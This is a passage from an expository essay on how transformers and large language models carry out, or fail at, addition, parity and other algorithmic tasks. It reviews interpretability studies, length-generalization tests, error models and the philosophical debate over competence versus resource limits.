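The carry flag is a real example of a function like quus. It equals the hundreds digit on all 10,000 sums in the training range, so no test on those sums could distinguish the two. Xu and colleagues had predicted the same behavior for the first digit beyond the training range. In the sorting case, by contrast, a suitable test at the training length was enough to make the distinction.

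A high score on held-out sums does not necessarily show that a model computes addition. If a random fifth of the two-digit sums is withheld, the remaining sums still contain every column case (a pair of digits plus any carry) found in the withheld ones. A program that only looks up column cases from the training sums would therefore score 100%. The same program would score 0% if every withheld sum had a pair of units digits that appears in none of the training sums.

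### Counting instead of tracking

Parity networks can also be right on nearly all random strings and wrong on unusual ones of the same length. In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) studied how a network with few layers can reproduce a finite-state machine that takes one step per symbol. They call a solution a shortcut if it uses far fewer layers than the machine takes steps. They prove that a transformer whose depth grows with the logarithm of the input length can reproduce any such machine. For many machines, constant depth is enough.

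For parity, the shortcut needs one layer. Attention counts the ones, and the small network that follows it looks up whether the count is odd or even. This lookup needs more neurons for longer strings because there are more counts to cover. The construction is therefore compatible with Kozachinskiy and colleagues' proof that no single one-layer transformer computes parity at every length.

With a complete lookup table, this shortcut gives the right answer for every string up to the chosen length. If training fills in only part of the table, the shortcut can fail, but tests on random strings may barely show it. About 99.8% of random 100-bit strings contain between 35 and 65 ones, so a network could lack the right answer for most other counts and still score nearly perfectly.

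Liu and colleagues trained networks to simulate 19 machines on strings of 100 symbols, showing them the machine's correct state after every symbol. For each machine, the best of 20 runs was more than 99% accurate on new random strings. When they changed the proportion of ones in the parity strings, accuracy fell as the proportion moved away from one half, and the errors occurred at counts of ones that had been rare in training. Anil and colleagues had seen a similar failure in a language model tested on 30-bit strings.

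A recurrent network kept perfect accuracy in the same test, as did a transformer trained to write out each state and to favour recent tokens. Both follow the machine step by step, without using the total count. The ordinary transformers also failed on longer strings, and moving the training strings to different positions only partly fixed this. Longer strings introduce both unfamiliar positions and unfamiliar counts, whereas changing the proportion of ones introduces only unfamiliar counts.

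The evidence for counting comes mainly from this pattern of errors. Liu and colleagues also examined attention in networks trained on a different task, tracking moves along a line with a wall at each end, and found heads that located the most recent contact with a wall, as in their theoretical construction. They do not claim that their trained networks match the constructions in general.

### Addition circuits and the carries they miss

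For addition, researchers have traced the procedure in enough detail to predict specific wrong answers. Quirke and Barez (2023), in *Understanding Addition in Transformers*, studied a one-layer network with three attention heads that adds five-digit numbers and writes the leading digit first. Its training covered less than 0.1% of the ten billion possible sums. To work out the thousands digit of the answer, the network combines three pieces of information:

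1. One head adds the two thousands digits and ignores any carry, which gives one of ten results.
2. Another head checks whether the hundreds digits add up to at least 10, exactly 9 or less than 9.
3. The third head checks whether the tens digits add up to at least 10.

The results of these checks can combine in 10 × 3 × 2 = 60 ways. Quirke and Barez think the small network inside the layer stores the right digit for each combination, but they have not confirmed this by experiment. The heads repeat the checks for the next digit one step later, with slight variations for the first and last digits. Separate training runs for 10-digit and 15-digit numbers produced similar attention patterns.

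This procedure correctly computes 45 + 55 = 100. The tens add up to 9 and the units produce a carry, so the hundreds digit becomes 1. It fails on 445 + 555 = 1000. To find the thousands digit, the network uses only the hundreds and the tens, which each add up to 9 and produce no carry by themselves. The carry comes from the units, so the procedure gives 0 instead of 1.

Quirke and Barez predicted this weakness from their analysis and then confirmed it with sums of this kind. A second network with a different seed, training method and answer format had the same weakness. About one in every 75 random five-digit sums has two neighbouring columns that each add up to 9, with a carry coming in from the right. An overall accuracy of about 99% would show that the network gets some sums wrong, but knowing the mechanism also lets us predict which ones.

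The error occurs on sums of the length used in training, and a shortage of examples does not cause it. *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (Quirke, Neo and Barez, 2024) reports that the training data already included extra examples with long carry chains, and that adding more made training faster but did not remove the error in a one-layer network. The smallest design that removed it had two layers with three heads each.

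The larger networks use a third value for carries that are still undecided. A column counts as 1 if its digits add up to at least 10, 0 if at most 8, and U, for uncertain, if exactly 9. A U then takes the value of the column to its right. In 555 + 448, the hundreds and tens are both U and the units are 1. The tens therefore become 1, then the hundreds do too, so the answer, 1003, starts with 1. This rule can pass a carry through any number of columns instead of stopping after two.

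Quirke and colleagues trained 46 networks, most with two or three layers, to add, subtract or do both. Of these, 29 made fewer than ten errors in a million test questions. A computer search found the same set of subtasks, in a workable order, in all 27 of the accurate networks that could add. The networks differed in which attention heads performed each subtask and in how many heads did redundant work.

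Unlike in the sorting networks, different seeds here led to the same procedure. But the search looked specifically for the parts that this procedure requires, so it would not have recognized a different one. Stronger evidence comes from four networks in which the researchers changed the internal carry signal directly. Reversing only the carry that decided a digit changed that digit and no others.

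In *Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers*, Kruthoff (2024) found a similar division of labour in small networks that process the whole input at once. The first layer mostly adds the digits in each column, and the second determines where carries are needed and applies them. Kruthoff also reports suggestive evidence of this pattern in three language models with seven billion parameters.

None of these circuits shows how the networks would handle longer numbers, because the attention heads may have learned where to find the digit columns only in sums of one length.

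### How pretrained language models add small numbers

Pretrained language models learn arithmetic from general text, and two research groups have described very differently how the models do it. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied four models, including GPT-J and two versions of Llama 3, on short problems such as 226 − 68. Each number was a single token, so the models did not have to line up digits.

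The researchers first located the components involved by replacing one component's activity with its activity on a different problem and measuring how the answer changed. A few attention heads copy the numbers and the operation to the last position, where later layers build up the answer. In each of these layers, about 200 neurons, or 1.5% of the layer, are enough to produce correct answers.

Most of the important neurons follow simple rules. One responds when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180 and makes all answers in that range more likely. Others respond when one of the numbers lies in a certain range or when both are odd. No single rule gives the answer, but several together can. For example, suppose one neuron supports answers from 150 to 180, a second those from 155 to 165 and a third those ending in 8. Only 158, the answer to 226 − 68, gets support from all three.

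Nikankin and colleagues could assign 91% of the most important neurons to rules that each apply to certain problems. Removing the neurons for a rule reduced accuracy on the problems that rule applied to. They argue that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than one general algorithm or a separate memory of each answer.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, examined GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They found that the models represent a number by its place on a line and on several circles at once. On a circle with period T, the number a has the coordinates

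$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T}\right), \qquad T = 2,\ 5,\ 10,\ 100.$$

A line and a circle together form a helix, so they call the whole representation a generalized helix.

Adding two numbers then means adding their angles, as on a clock face, with no columns or carrying. On the circle with period 10, each unit is 36 degrees. For 37 + 85, the angles are 252 and 180 degrees, which add up to 432, or 72 after a full turn, so the answer ends in 2. On the circle with period 100, the same addition gives the last two digits, 22. All four periods divide 100, so 22 and 122 have the same angles on every circle and differ only in their position on the line.

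To test the account, Kantamneni and Tegmark changed the first number in a sum given to GPT-J, then replaced the model's internal representation of the new number with their nine-term helix formula for the original one. This raised the score of the original answer by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the model's full representation of the original number, 6.13 for a general nine-dimensional summary and 3.09 for a polynomial. The helix did worse than the general summary for dividing by 5, multiplying by 1.5 and solving a simple equation, so the models probably use further structure for those tasks.

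The two accounts may describe the same computation at different levels. A neuron that responds to odd numbers, or to answers with a certain last digit, could take its input from one of the fast circles, and a neuron that responds to a range could take its input from the slow circle and the line. Kantamneni and Tegmark were able to describe the inputs of individual neurons with helix formulas. Nikankin and colleagues accept that periodic features matter but consider them part of a more complicated mechanism.

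Work from 2026 helps connect the two accounts. According to *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B also uses its ordinary addition for months, weekdays and hours. To find the month six months after August, it adds 8 and 6 to get 14 and converts 14 to February. The paper isolates 28 neurons that write to circles of different periods, which links individual neurons to the rotation account, but it covers only one model. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) cites both earlier papers as evidence that models represent numbers on several circles.

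The range and parity neurons in the first account could plausibly implement the rotation in the second, but nobody seems to have shown that they do. The difference between the accounts matters for larger numbers, because a circle with period 10 gives the last digit of a number of any size, while a neuron for answers between 150 and 180 is useful only in that range. In GPT-J, even the basic representation changes abruptly at 100, so a description that fits two-digit numbers may not fit three-digit ones.

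### What ablation cannot establish

Ablation can miss components that duplicate each other. Quirke and colleagues mapped their networks by removing components one at a time and noting which removals caused errors, then kept only the components on the map. In a five-digit addition network, the 48 mapped components, out of 152, preserved 94% of the original accuracy, while a random set of the same size preserved none. In the six-digit networks that could both add and subtract, the mapped components preserved only about half the accuracy on subtractions with positive answers and 37% on those with negative answers.

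The missing components were attention heads that pass on the borrowed 1 in subtraction. The map had left them out because removing any one of them had almost no effect, since the others did the same job. Restoring about ten components brought subtraction back to at least 94%. A component may therefore belong to the procedure even if removing it alone changes little.

The result also depends on the test inputs. In most of Gatmiry and colleagues' two-stage sorting networks, removing the second layer's attention ruined the sorting of random lists but did no harm where the next number was only 1 higher. If the researchers had tested only lists of consecutive integers, they would have concluded that most of these networks did not need that attention.

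A network can generalize to longer lists even if its second layer's attention is unnecessary. When Gatmiry and colleagues gave each layer two attention heads instead of one, every network in the comparison was single-stage, and all of them generalized to longer lists, as did one-layer networks with two heads. Single-stage networks with one head failed because attention could not separate crowded values. A second head apparently solves that problem without a second layer.

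An explanation of correct answers may not explain wrong ones. Nikankin and colleagues located their circuits using only problems that the models solved, and Kantamneni and Tegmark also used only solved problems in their replacement experiments. GPT-J got 19.5% of the sums of numbers below 100 wrong, and these experiments do not show whether it made errors while using the same method on those sums or did something else.

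## Long sums in large language models

Nobody outside the companies that build large language models knows exactly which sums the training data contained. Researchers therefore can't tell whether errors on 20-digit sums fall outside a model's training range. They can still measure accuracy at each length and study the wrong answers. It also matters whether the model answers at once, writes out its working first or runs a program, since these are different ways of adding.

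### Answers without written working

In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) gave six models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic 100 sums at each length from 1 to 100 digits. Each sum added two random numbers of equal length, and the prompt asked for just the answer. A reply containing several numbers counted as correct if any one of them was the right sum. None of the other prompts the researchers tried raised accuracy significantly.

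Accuracy fell well below 100% for all six models as the numbers got longer, and most already made a noticeable number of errors at 20 digits. Larger models generally did better. Some models were more accurate at certain lengths than at slightly shorter ones. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so their successors may do better.

Reasoning models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro can generate hidden working before the visible reply, even when asked for just the answer. Bie and colleagues don't state the reasoning settings they used, so some of these scores may come from a scratchpad that nobody inspected.

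Two types of error account for most of the wrong answers. In a misalignment error, the model adds the numbers as if one had shifted sideways. In a close-carry error, it carries a 1 when a column adds to only 9, or fails to carry when the column adds to exactly 10. The table gives the share of each model's errors that fit one of these types, and the number of digits its tokenizer puts in each token.

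| Model | Share of errors explained (%) | Digits per token |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 87.9 | up to 3 |
| GPT-4o | 77.5 | up to 3 |
| GPT-5 | 62.9 | up to 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.4 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.4 | 1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.6 | 1 |

Some of the remaining errors were runaway answers, at least 50% too long and sometimes thousands of digits long.

Most of GPT-5's and Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors were misalignments. For example, 271828 + 314159 is 585987, but shifting the first number one place to the left gives 2718280 + 314159 = 3032439. Bie and colleagues counted an answer as misaligned if its first six digits matched those of a sum shifted by up to ten places. A random answer would pass this test about once in 50,000 tries. A model that gives such an answer can apparently still add two digits, at least in the first few columns, but takes them from the wrong places. Zhou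 and colleagues saw similar errors in small networks just beyond their training range.

Tokenization seems to contribute to the problem. GPT-5's tokenizer splits a number into groups of three digits from the left, so 12345678 becomes 123, 456 and 78. GPT-5 was significantly more accurate when the number of digits was a multiple of three, which leaves no shorter group at the end. In GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1, misalignment errors also rose and fell with a period of three digits, and the most common shift was three places, or one full token. The Gemini and Gemma models tokenize each digit separately. Their errors had no such period, and their most common shift was one place.

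The models that use single-digit tokens made more misalignment errors overall, so longer tokens may help a model keep digits aligned if every token has the same number of digits. GPT-5 tends to do better at 60 digits than at 59, so length alone does not determine how hard a sum is for it.

### Carries that start further to the right

Most of Claude Opus 4.1's errors were close-carry errors, in which a column's sum is close to 10 and a false or missed carry makes the digit to its left wrong by one. In 52 + 37 = 89, the units add up to 9, and a false carry gives 99. In 54 + 36 = 90, they add up to 10, and a missed carry gives 80. Writing the leading digit first makes such errors more likely, because that digit can depend on carries from digits the model has not yet written.

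Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, propose that language models look only one column ahead. They tested Mistral-7B, Gemma-7B and Llama-3-8B on prompts such as "147 + 255 =", which the models had to complete without working. On their account, a model adds the two hundreds digits and then checks the tens:

- If the tens digits add up to 10 or more, it adds a carry.
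- If they add up to 8 or less, it adds none.
- If they add up to exactly 9, the carry depends on the units, which the model ignores, so it picks at random.

In 147 + 255, the tens add up to 9, so the rule gives 3 as the first digit half the time, although the answer is 402. Quirke and Barez's one-layer network had a similar weakness, but it looked two columns ahead.

Mistral and Gemma had trouble with the first digit in exactly these undecided cases, both when the units produced a carry (246 + 155 = 401) and when they did not (256 + 142 = 398). The researchers also trained simple classifiers to read the answer's digits from the models' internal vectors as the models wrote the first digit. The classifiers recovered the first digit reliably, but the units digit less than 24% of the time. Llama-3 writes three digits as one token, and on six-digit sums it made the same kind of error at the boundary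 between its two tokens.

The numerical match is less exact than it appears. Baeumel and colleagues calculate that the rule gets the first digit right 97.4% of the time, and the two models, each tested with and without a worked example in the prompt, scored between 94.6% and 98.0%. But the calculation treats all 19 possible sums of two digits as equally likely. With random digits, a column adds up to 9 one time in ten, so a rule that guesses in those cases is right 95% of the time. Three of the four scores are above that, which suggests the models do somewhat better than guessing.

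Adding more numbers at once makes the carry harder to predict. With four numbers, the carry can be as large as 3, and the next column alone doesn't determine it in about 30% of cases. The accuracy of Mistral and Gemma fell roughly as expected if they check only the next column, though it was even lower than expected with eight or more numbers. The tests covered only models with seven or eight billion parameters, so larger models may use more columns to predict the carry.

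The lookahead rule could explain errors on only about half of the close carries that Bie and colleagues count, where a column adds up to 9 or 10. If the column's own digits add up to 9, the carry depends on columns further right. If they add up to 8 with an incoming carry, or to 10 without one, looking one column ahead is enough. With random digits, the first case makes up about 53% of close carries. If the larger models use the same rule, nearly all their close-carry errors should be in the first case, but Bie and colleagues do not report errors separately for the two cases.

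Bie and colleagues conclude that current models have no reliable implementation of addition and fall back on error-prone strategies, even though the transformer architecture can add exactly. The accuracy figures directly support the claim that the models lack a reliable implementation. It is harder to judge from outputs whether they fall back on other strategies, because ordinary column addition with frequent slips would probably also produce shifted numbers and missed carries.

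### Whether the error rate stays constant

Bie and colleagues describe close-carry errors with a one-parameter formula. They assume that the model gets all other columns right and makes an error at each close carry with the same probability p, whatever happened at earlier ones. A sum with n close carries then comes out right with probability

$$(1-p)^n.$$

About a fifth of the columns in a random sum are close carries, so a 20-digit sum has about four and a 100-digit sum about 20. If a model has an independent probability p = 0.02 of getting each close carry wrong, its accuracy is 0.98⁴ ≈ 92% at 20 digits and 0.98²⁰ ≈ 67% at 100.

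To test the formula, the researchers selected sums with exactly 15 close carries, which are typically about 75 digits long. They set p to match each model's overall error rate and counted how many close carries the model got right before its first error. If errors are independent, the probability of exactly i correct close carries before the first error is $p(1-p)^i$. The formula fitted Gemma 3 well. Several other models made fewer errors at the last close carry than predicted, consistent with their higher accuracy on the final digits. GPT-5 made too few close-carry errors on these sums for a strong test.

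The test leaves out misaligned answers, which are the main problem for some models. Because it keeps the number of close carries fixed, it also cannot show whether p stays the same at other lengths. If p were 0.02 at 20 digits but 0.05 at 100, accuracy at 100 digits would be 36% instead of 67%.

Comparisons across lengths suggest that the error rate does rise. Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, tested models including Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 without tools. The tasks were addition, replacing each letter in a string by the next one, and multiplying strings of symbols from quantum mechanics. A constant error rate did not fit any of the 19 combinations of model and task. Accuracy stayed high on short inputs and then fell faster than a constant rate allows. The researchers describe it with the formula

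$$\text{accuracy} = \exp\left(-\beta_0\, N\, \alpha^{N-1}\right),$$

where N is the number of steps, β₀ is the error rate per step in the shortest task, and α is the factor by which that rate grows with each added step. The table compares a constant error rate of 0.1% with one that starts at 0.1% and grows by 5% per step.

| Steps | Constant rate: accuracy (%) | Growing rate: accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
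| 20 | 98 | 95 |
| 40 | 96 | 76 |
| 60 | 94 | 34 |
| 80 | 92 | 2 |

Three other formulas with a similar shape fitted about as well, so the data show that errors accumulate faster than they would at a constant rate, but not which formula they follow. Accuracy fell to one half at lengths between 7 and 344, depending on the model and task. These models accept inputs of around 100,000 tokens or more, so a shortage of positions cannot be the main cause of the decline. However, each prompt contained ten problems, so longer sums also meant a much longer reply, and the experiment does not separate the effect of sum length from that of reply length.

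In the quantum-mechanics task, Gemini 2.5 Pro handled longer strings when Hou and colleagues divided them into parts, each in its own prompt. Each position in a string requires a lookup in a small table and an update to a running factor with four possible values. The length at which the model was right half the time rose from about 80 for undivided strings to 136 with two parts and 155 with three. The weights were the same throughout, so the model could carry out steps in short pieces that it got wrong in one long run. The researchers did not try this with addition, where the parts would also have to pass on a carry.

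### Errors when the model reasons first

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, found that a constant error rate also fits poorly when models reason before answering. They tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 on eight tasks, using about 200,000 prompts in all. They propose that attention gives a little weight to irrelevant tokens, and that the resulting error grows with the length of the task until it exceeds a threshold and produces a wrong token. Under this explanation, errors at different steps are not independent, because the same slightly wrong attention weights affect every step.

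For a task of length c, they derive the accuracy

$$a = \frac{\gamma\!\left(\frac{q}{2},\, \frac{q}{2rc^2}\right)}{\Gamma\!\left(\frac{q}{2}\right)},$$

where γ is the incomplete gamma function and Γ the complete one. The number r measures the noise per token, and q is roughly the number of wrong tokens that compete with the right one. For q = 2 the formula simplifies to

$$a = 1 - e^{-1/(rc^2)}.$$

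With r = 0.0001, accuracy is 98% at length 50, 63% at length 100 and 22% at length 200.

For ordinary addition, this curve fitted Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek R1 but not Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose errors were erratic. Raju and Netrapalli suspected that Pro used different algorithms at different lengths. Their new prompt avoided the word "addition" and told the model to split each number into a list of digits, process them in a fixed way and write down every intermediate result. With this prompt, Pro's accuracy also followed the curve. If their explanation is right, Pro could use the same procedure at every length when instructed but did not do so by default.

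The good fits are weaker evidence for the proposed cause. The researchers inferred attention errors from accuracy alone, without examining attention weights, and Hou and colleagues' very different formula also produces a plateau followed by a steep fall.

An experiment with multiplication supports the idea that models lose track of the relevant tokens. Raju and Netrapalli had Gemini 2.5 Flash multiply 7,869 by numbers of various lengths. In some trials they prompted it to write the numbers as polynomials first, so that each digit came with a power of x marking its place. Flash did better with this prompt than either Flash or Gemini 2.5 Pro did with an ordinary one. The powers of x serve much the same purpose as Zhou and colleagues' index hints, but they helped without retraining.

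### Letters for digits, and numbers in reverse order

Yan, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Addition?*, also asked models for step-by-step working, on numbers of up to 20 digits. They reason that a model that has learned the rule of addition should be able to apply it to other symbols and give the same answer whichever number comes first.

The first test replaced the ten digits with ten letters, so that 1996 + 126 = 2122 became dcce + dae = adaa. The prompt explained the column method and included a full addition table for the letters and two worked examples, so the models only had to follow instructions. Accuracy is in percent.

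| Model | Digits | Letters |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.8 | 7.5 |
| GPT-4o | 93.4 | 9.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 98.9 | 16.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (experimental version, with thinking) | 99.2 | 56.0 |

Yan and colleagues conclude that models add by matching familiar patterns and have not learned the rule. They report in their abstract that accuracy is 7.5% or less when letters replace digits, but their own results include several higher scores. Gemini scored 56%, so the failure is more severe in some models than in others.

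Tokenization may explain part of the loss in accuracy, since a tokenizer can merge several letters into one token. It cannot explain all of it, because on numbers of up to three digits, Qwen2.5-7B got 55% of sums right when letters stood for digits but only 1% when digits stood for other digits. The usual meaning of the digits probably interfered.

The test shows that these models cannot easily transfer their procedure to new symbols. They may still have a procedure for ordinary digits, just as a pocket calculator can add numbers but not letters. Further training did not produce a transferable rule in Qwen2.5-7B. After fine-tuning on ordinary sums, it scored 97.2% with digits and 0% with letters. After fine-tuning on letters, it scored 30.7% with letters and 0% with digits, though the score with digits may only mean that it now answered in letters.

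For the second test, the researchers gave some models 50,000 pairs of numbers in both orders, with ten attempts each. By the strictest criterion, which required all ten attempts to agree, Llama 3.3 70B failed in one order and succeeded in the other on 1,771 pairs, or 3.5%. Qwen2.5-72B did so on only 25. Random slips would rarely produce such a split, so the order of the numbers must affect how these models add. Misalignment may explain this. In Bie and colleagues' study, every model except GPT-5 nearly always shifted the first number left relative to the second, so swapping the numbers would change the error.

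Many models also got worse at four to six digits and then improved at eight to ten. Yan and colleagues take this as a sign that the models use separate heuristics for different lengths. GPT-5's results at digit lengths that are multiples of three suggest that tokenization could have a similar effect.

Long chains of carries need not be the hardest case when a model writes out its working. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) compares three checkpoints from different stages of post-training. All three did best on sums in which a carry runs through every digit, with accuracies between 96.8% and 100%. They did worst, at 65.6% to 73.8%, on sums that look as if they contain a long chain of carries but don't. The models may have a habit of always carrying, which would give the right answer on the first kind of sum and the wrong answer on the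 second.

### The Tower of Hanoi

A related dispute concerns the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. According to Raju and Netrapalli's summary, *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee et al., 2025) suggested that language models' reasoning collapses beyond a certain threshold.

Exact-match scoring can produce a collapse here even if accuracy per move stays the same. The shortest solution for n disks has $2^n - 1$ moves, so each added disk roughly doubles the length of the answer. At 99.9% accuracy per move, a model would solve 88% of puzzles with 7 disks, 36% with 10 and 2% with 12.

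Output limits are resource limits in the strict sense, and they can add to the effect. A Tower of Hanoi solution for 15 disks has 32,767 moves, or about 330,000 tokens at ten tokens per move. A model that can write only 100,000 tokens will fail even if it can apply the method correctly.

Raju and Netrapalli used a version in which the output limit is less likely to matter. They kept the number of disks at ten and asked for only the first c moves. Even a complete solution has only 1,023 moves, or about 10,000 tokens at the same rate, not counting any hidden working. They also supplied a rule that the position of the lowest 1 in the move's number, written in binary, determines which disk moves. Move 12, for example, is 1100 in binary. Its lowest 1 is third from the right, so the third-smallest disk moves.

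Accuracy still collapsed as c grew, and the decline fitted the researchers' error formula. Because the models did not have to discover the method, the researchers attribute the collapse to accumulated small errors rather than a failure of reasoning. A model can therefore fail at a long puzzle even when given an explicit method. The experiment does not show whether the models would have found the method without help.

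### Sums with code

Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better when Bie and colleagues let it run code, and its accuracy no longer fell significantly as the numbers got longer. It usually wrote a short Python script to do the addition, so its score is weak evidence about whether its own weights can add long numbers. The remaining errors occurred when the model did not use the tool or copied the answer incorrectly.

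## Wrong function or limited resource: how to tell

Most people cannot add two 20-digit numbers in their heads but can add them on paper. They already know the method, and the paper holds digits and carries that they would otherwise forget. According to the calculator reply, transformers fail on long inputs for a similar reason: their weights contain a correct method, but something the method needs runs out. The opposing view is that the weights contain no such method.

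### Competence and performance

The calculator reply relies on the linguist Noam Chomsky's 1965 distinction between competence and performance. In the usual formulation, competence is the internal knowledge behind an ability, and performance is what a system observably does. *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) applies the distinction to language models. A student who cheats can perform well without competence, and one who panics can perform badly despite knowing the material.

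Millière and Rathkopf redefine performance and competence to avoid attributing knowledge to a network. Performance is how closely behaviour meets a standard of success, and competence is the computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. As with Kripke's objection to dispositions, someone has to specify the ideal conditions before a wrong answer can count for or against competence.

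Millière and Rathkopf think that researchers often suspect a model of giving right answers without competence, but seldom consider that a model may give wrong answers despite having it. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* notes that Firestone had already warned in 2020 that differences in how people and machines receive a task can hide competence. For example, Lakretz and colleagues found that people did better than language models on sentences with deeply nested clauses. But the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had seen no examples. When Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better.

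The choice of test can also hide what a model has learned. To test whether a model expects a plural verb after "The keys to the cabinet", one can compare the probabilities it gives to "is" and "are", or prompt it to say which should come next. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, tried both methods on six models and found that comparing probabilities directly generally gave equal or better results. Both methods tested the same weights, so a wrong answer to the prompt does not prove that the model lacks the rule.

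This defence doesn't apply to the small transformers in most length tests. Researchers train them from scratch on sums alone, so there are no instructions to misread. The length test already measures their ability directly, because it scores the tokens they make most probable.

A shortage of computation is a better candidate. Geiping and colleagues built a language model that can repeat the same layers as many times as the user chooses. Millière and Rathkopf describe its answers to a puzzle about someone who puts glow sticks in jars and has to buy larger jars because "the ___ were too big". After a few rounds the model favoured "jars", and after more rounds it favoured "glow sticks", which is correct. The weights had not changed, so the error came from having too few rounds. A shortage of rounds does not explain the failures of Ito and colleagues' ordinary looped transformers, which had enough.

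Millière and Rathkopf also discuss interference, where a network contains a general method but another process spoils its output. Nanda and colleagues found that a transformer learning modular addition had already formed a general method while memorized answers still lowered its accuracy on new problems. Further training removed the memorized answers. This failure was due to neither a wrong method nor a limited resource, because the network already had the right method and only needed to lose the memorized answers.

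### When a failure counts as auxiliary

If any failure can be blamed on something other than a lack of competence, the distinction explains nothing. Millière and Rathkopf therefore ask whether the cause of a failure lies in the parts and operations that explain the system's successes. If it lies elsewhere, the failure is auxiliary and so isn't evidence against competence.

The criterion works well for a panicking student, since panic does not explain the student's correct answers, but less well for a calculator. The eight-digit store takes part in every correct short sum, so an overflow would count against the calculator's competence. To avoid this, one has to add that the store works properly and is merely too small. But that is the definition of a resource limit, and it raises again Handfield and Bird's question of why the processor alone should determine what the calculator does.

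The criterion gives a clearer answer for a transformer that reads the wrong digits on long sums. The transformer looks for those digits with the same attention that finds them on short sums, so the failure is not auxiliary, even if the network adds the digits correctly once it has read them.

A network can contain a correct rule for adding a column and still reliably give wrong sums because it applies the rule to the wrong digits. Similarly, in an example from *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025), the same map of Toronto can reliably lead a walker to the right place or the wrong one, depending on how the walker aligns it with the compass. A network that misapplies a correct rule in this way has learned part of a procedure for addition. On the procedural reading, though, it computes addition only if it has the whole procedure, including the part that finds the digits.

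The criterion can be hard to apply, as a dispute about letter puzzles shows. Lewis and Mitchell found that language models did worse at puzzles such as "ABC becomes ABE, so what does MNO become?" when the alphabet was scrambled, and concluded that the models lack a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the scrambled version requires counting places in the alphabet, which the models do badly without a code interpreter. People also have to keep count, but they can look back at the alphabet. The reply is reasonable here because counting is separate from analogy. The same argument would not work for a failure at parity, where keeping track of the ones is the task.

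Millière and Rathkopf hold that a network can be competent at addition even if its method differs from the human one, provided the method is general. A network that had memorized a giant table of sums would not qualify, even if its answers were right. Failure on longer inputs is evidence that the method isn't general, so on their view it counts against competence until someone finds another cause.

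### A memory separate from the program

The pencil-and-paper defence works for people because they can take more paper without changing their method. *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (Fodor and Pylyshyn, 1988) compared classical computers, which work on structured symbols, with the neural networks of the time. It described a network's output as depending on which nodes connect to which, the weights of those connections, the settings of individual nodes, such as thresholds, and the activity on the input nodes.

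This description supports a serious objection to the calculator reply. An engineer can enlarge a calculator's store to twelve digits and keep the same adding circuit, but nothing on the list is a store that could be enlarged without changing the program. Enlarging the network means adding nodes, which bring new connections and weights, and these determine the output, so the result is a different network. If memory and program cannot be separated, "the same procedure with more memory" has no clear meaning.

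Fodor and Pylyshyn make an exception for networks that an engineer uses to implement a Turing machine, which has a memory separate from its program. They deny only that a network with structured symbols would still be a network, in their sense, at the level that explains thought. For arithmetic, the question is whether training produces a network that implements a Turing machine in this way.

The objection applies less well to transformers than to the networks of 1988. A transformer's input and scratchpad form a store that attention reads from, and this store grows while the weights stay the same. Output tokens and the rounds of a looped transformer are therefore separable from the procedure, but learned position vectors, which are weights, and the layers of a standard transformer are not. The objection is strong against the claim that a network with learned absolute positions merely ran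 out of positions, but weak against the claim that a model ran out of scratchpad.

*On the proper treatment of connectionism* offers a different defence, based on networks that satisfy many soft numerical constraints at once. Strict rules can describe such a network's competence, although its performance typically deviates from them. A network could then be competent at addition without having a separate program for it. But more than one rule may be a candidate for describing a network's competence. Xu and colleagues' networks with absolute positions gave answers close to those of a function that adds only the last n digits of each number. That function is the better candidate because it describes their outputs on both short and long sums, while addition describes only their outputs on short ones.

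### Sudden and gradual declines

Barman and colleagues accept that a system can follow a rule and still do worse on long inputs, because of limits on memory or integer precision, for example. But they expect its accuracy to decline gradually. If accuracy collapses just beyond the training range, they infer that the system learned regularities specific to that range. To test this, they fine-tuned pretrained language models on sums of numbers with up to n digits. The table gives exact match in percent, averaged over three starting points.

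| Model | n | Up to n digits | n + 1 and n + 2 | n + 3 and n + 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM-135M | 6 | 94.7 | 15.9 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15 | 94.4 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 20 | 76.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, column positions | 20 | 91.8 | 72.9 | 34.2 |
| Lucie-7B | 30 | 98.6 | 13.6 | 2.3 |

Lucie-7B is the clearest case because it was nearly perfect inside the training range. With one or two extra digits, its accuracy fell to 13.6%. A constant error rate per digit would have lowered it only slightly.

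Resource limits can also cause a sudden collapse, so a collapse alone is not evidence against one. An eight-digit calculator adds correctly until a sum no longer fits. Integer precision, one of Barman and colleagues' own examples, also causes sudden failure in ordinary computers, because a counter with a fixed number of bits is exact up to its largest value and wrong at the next. Running out of positions or output tokens is equally abrupt.

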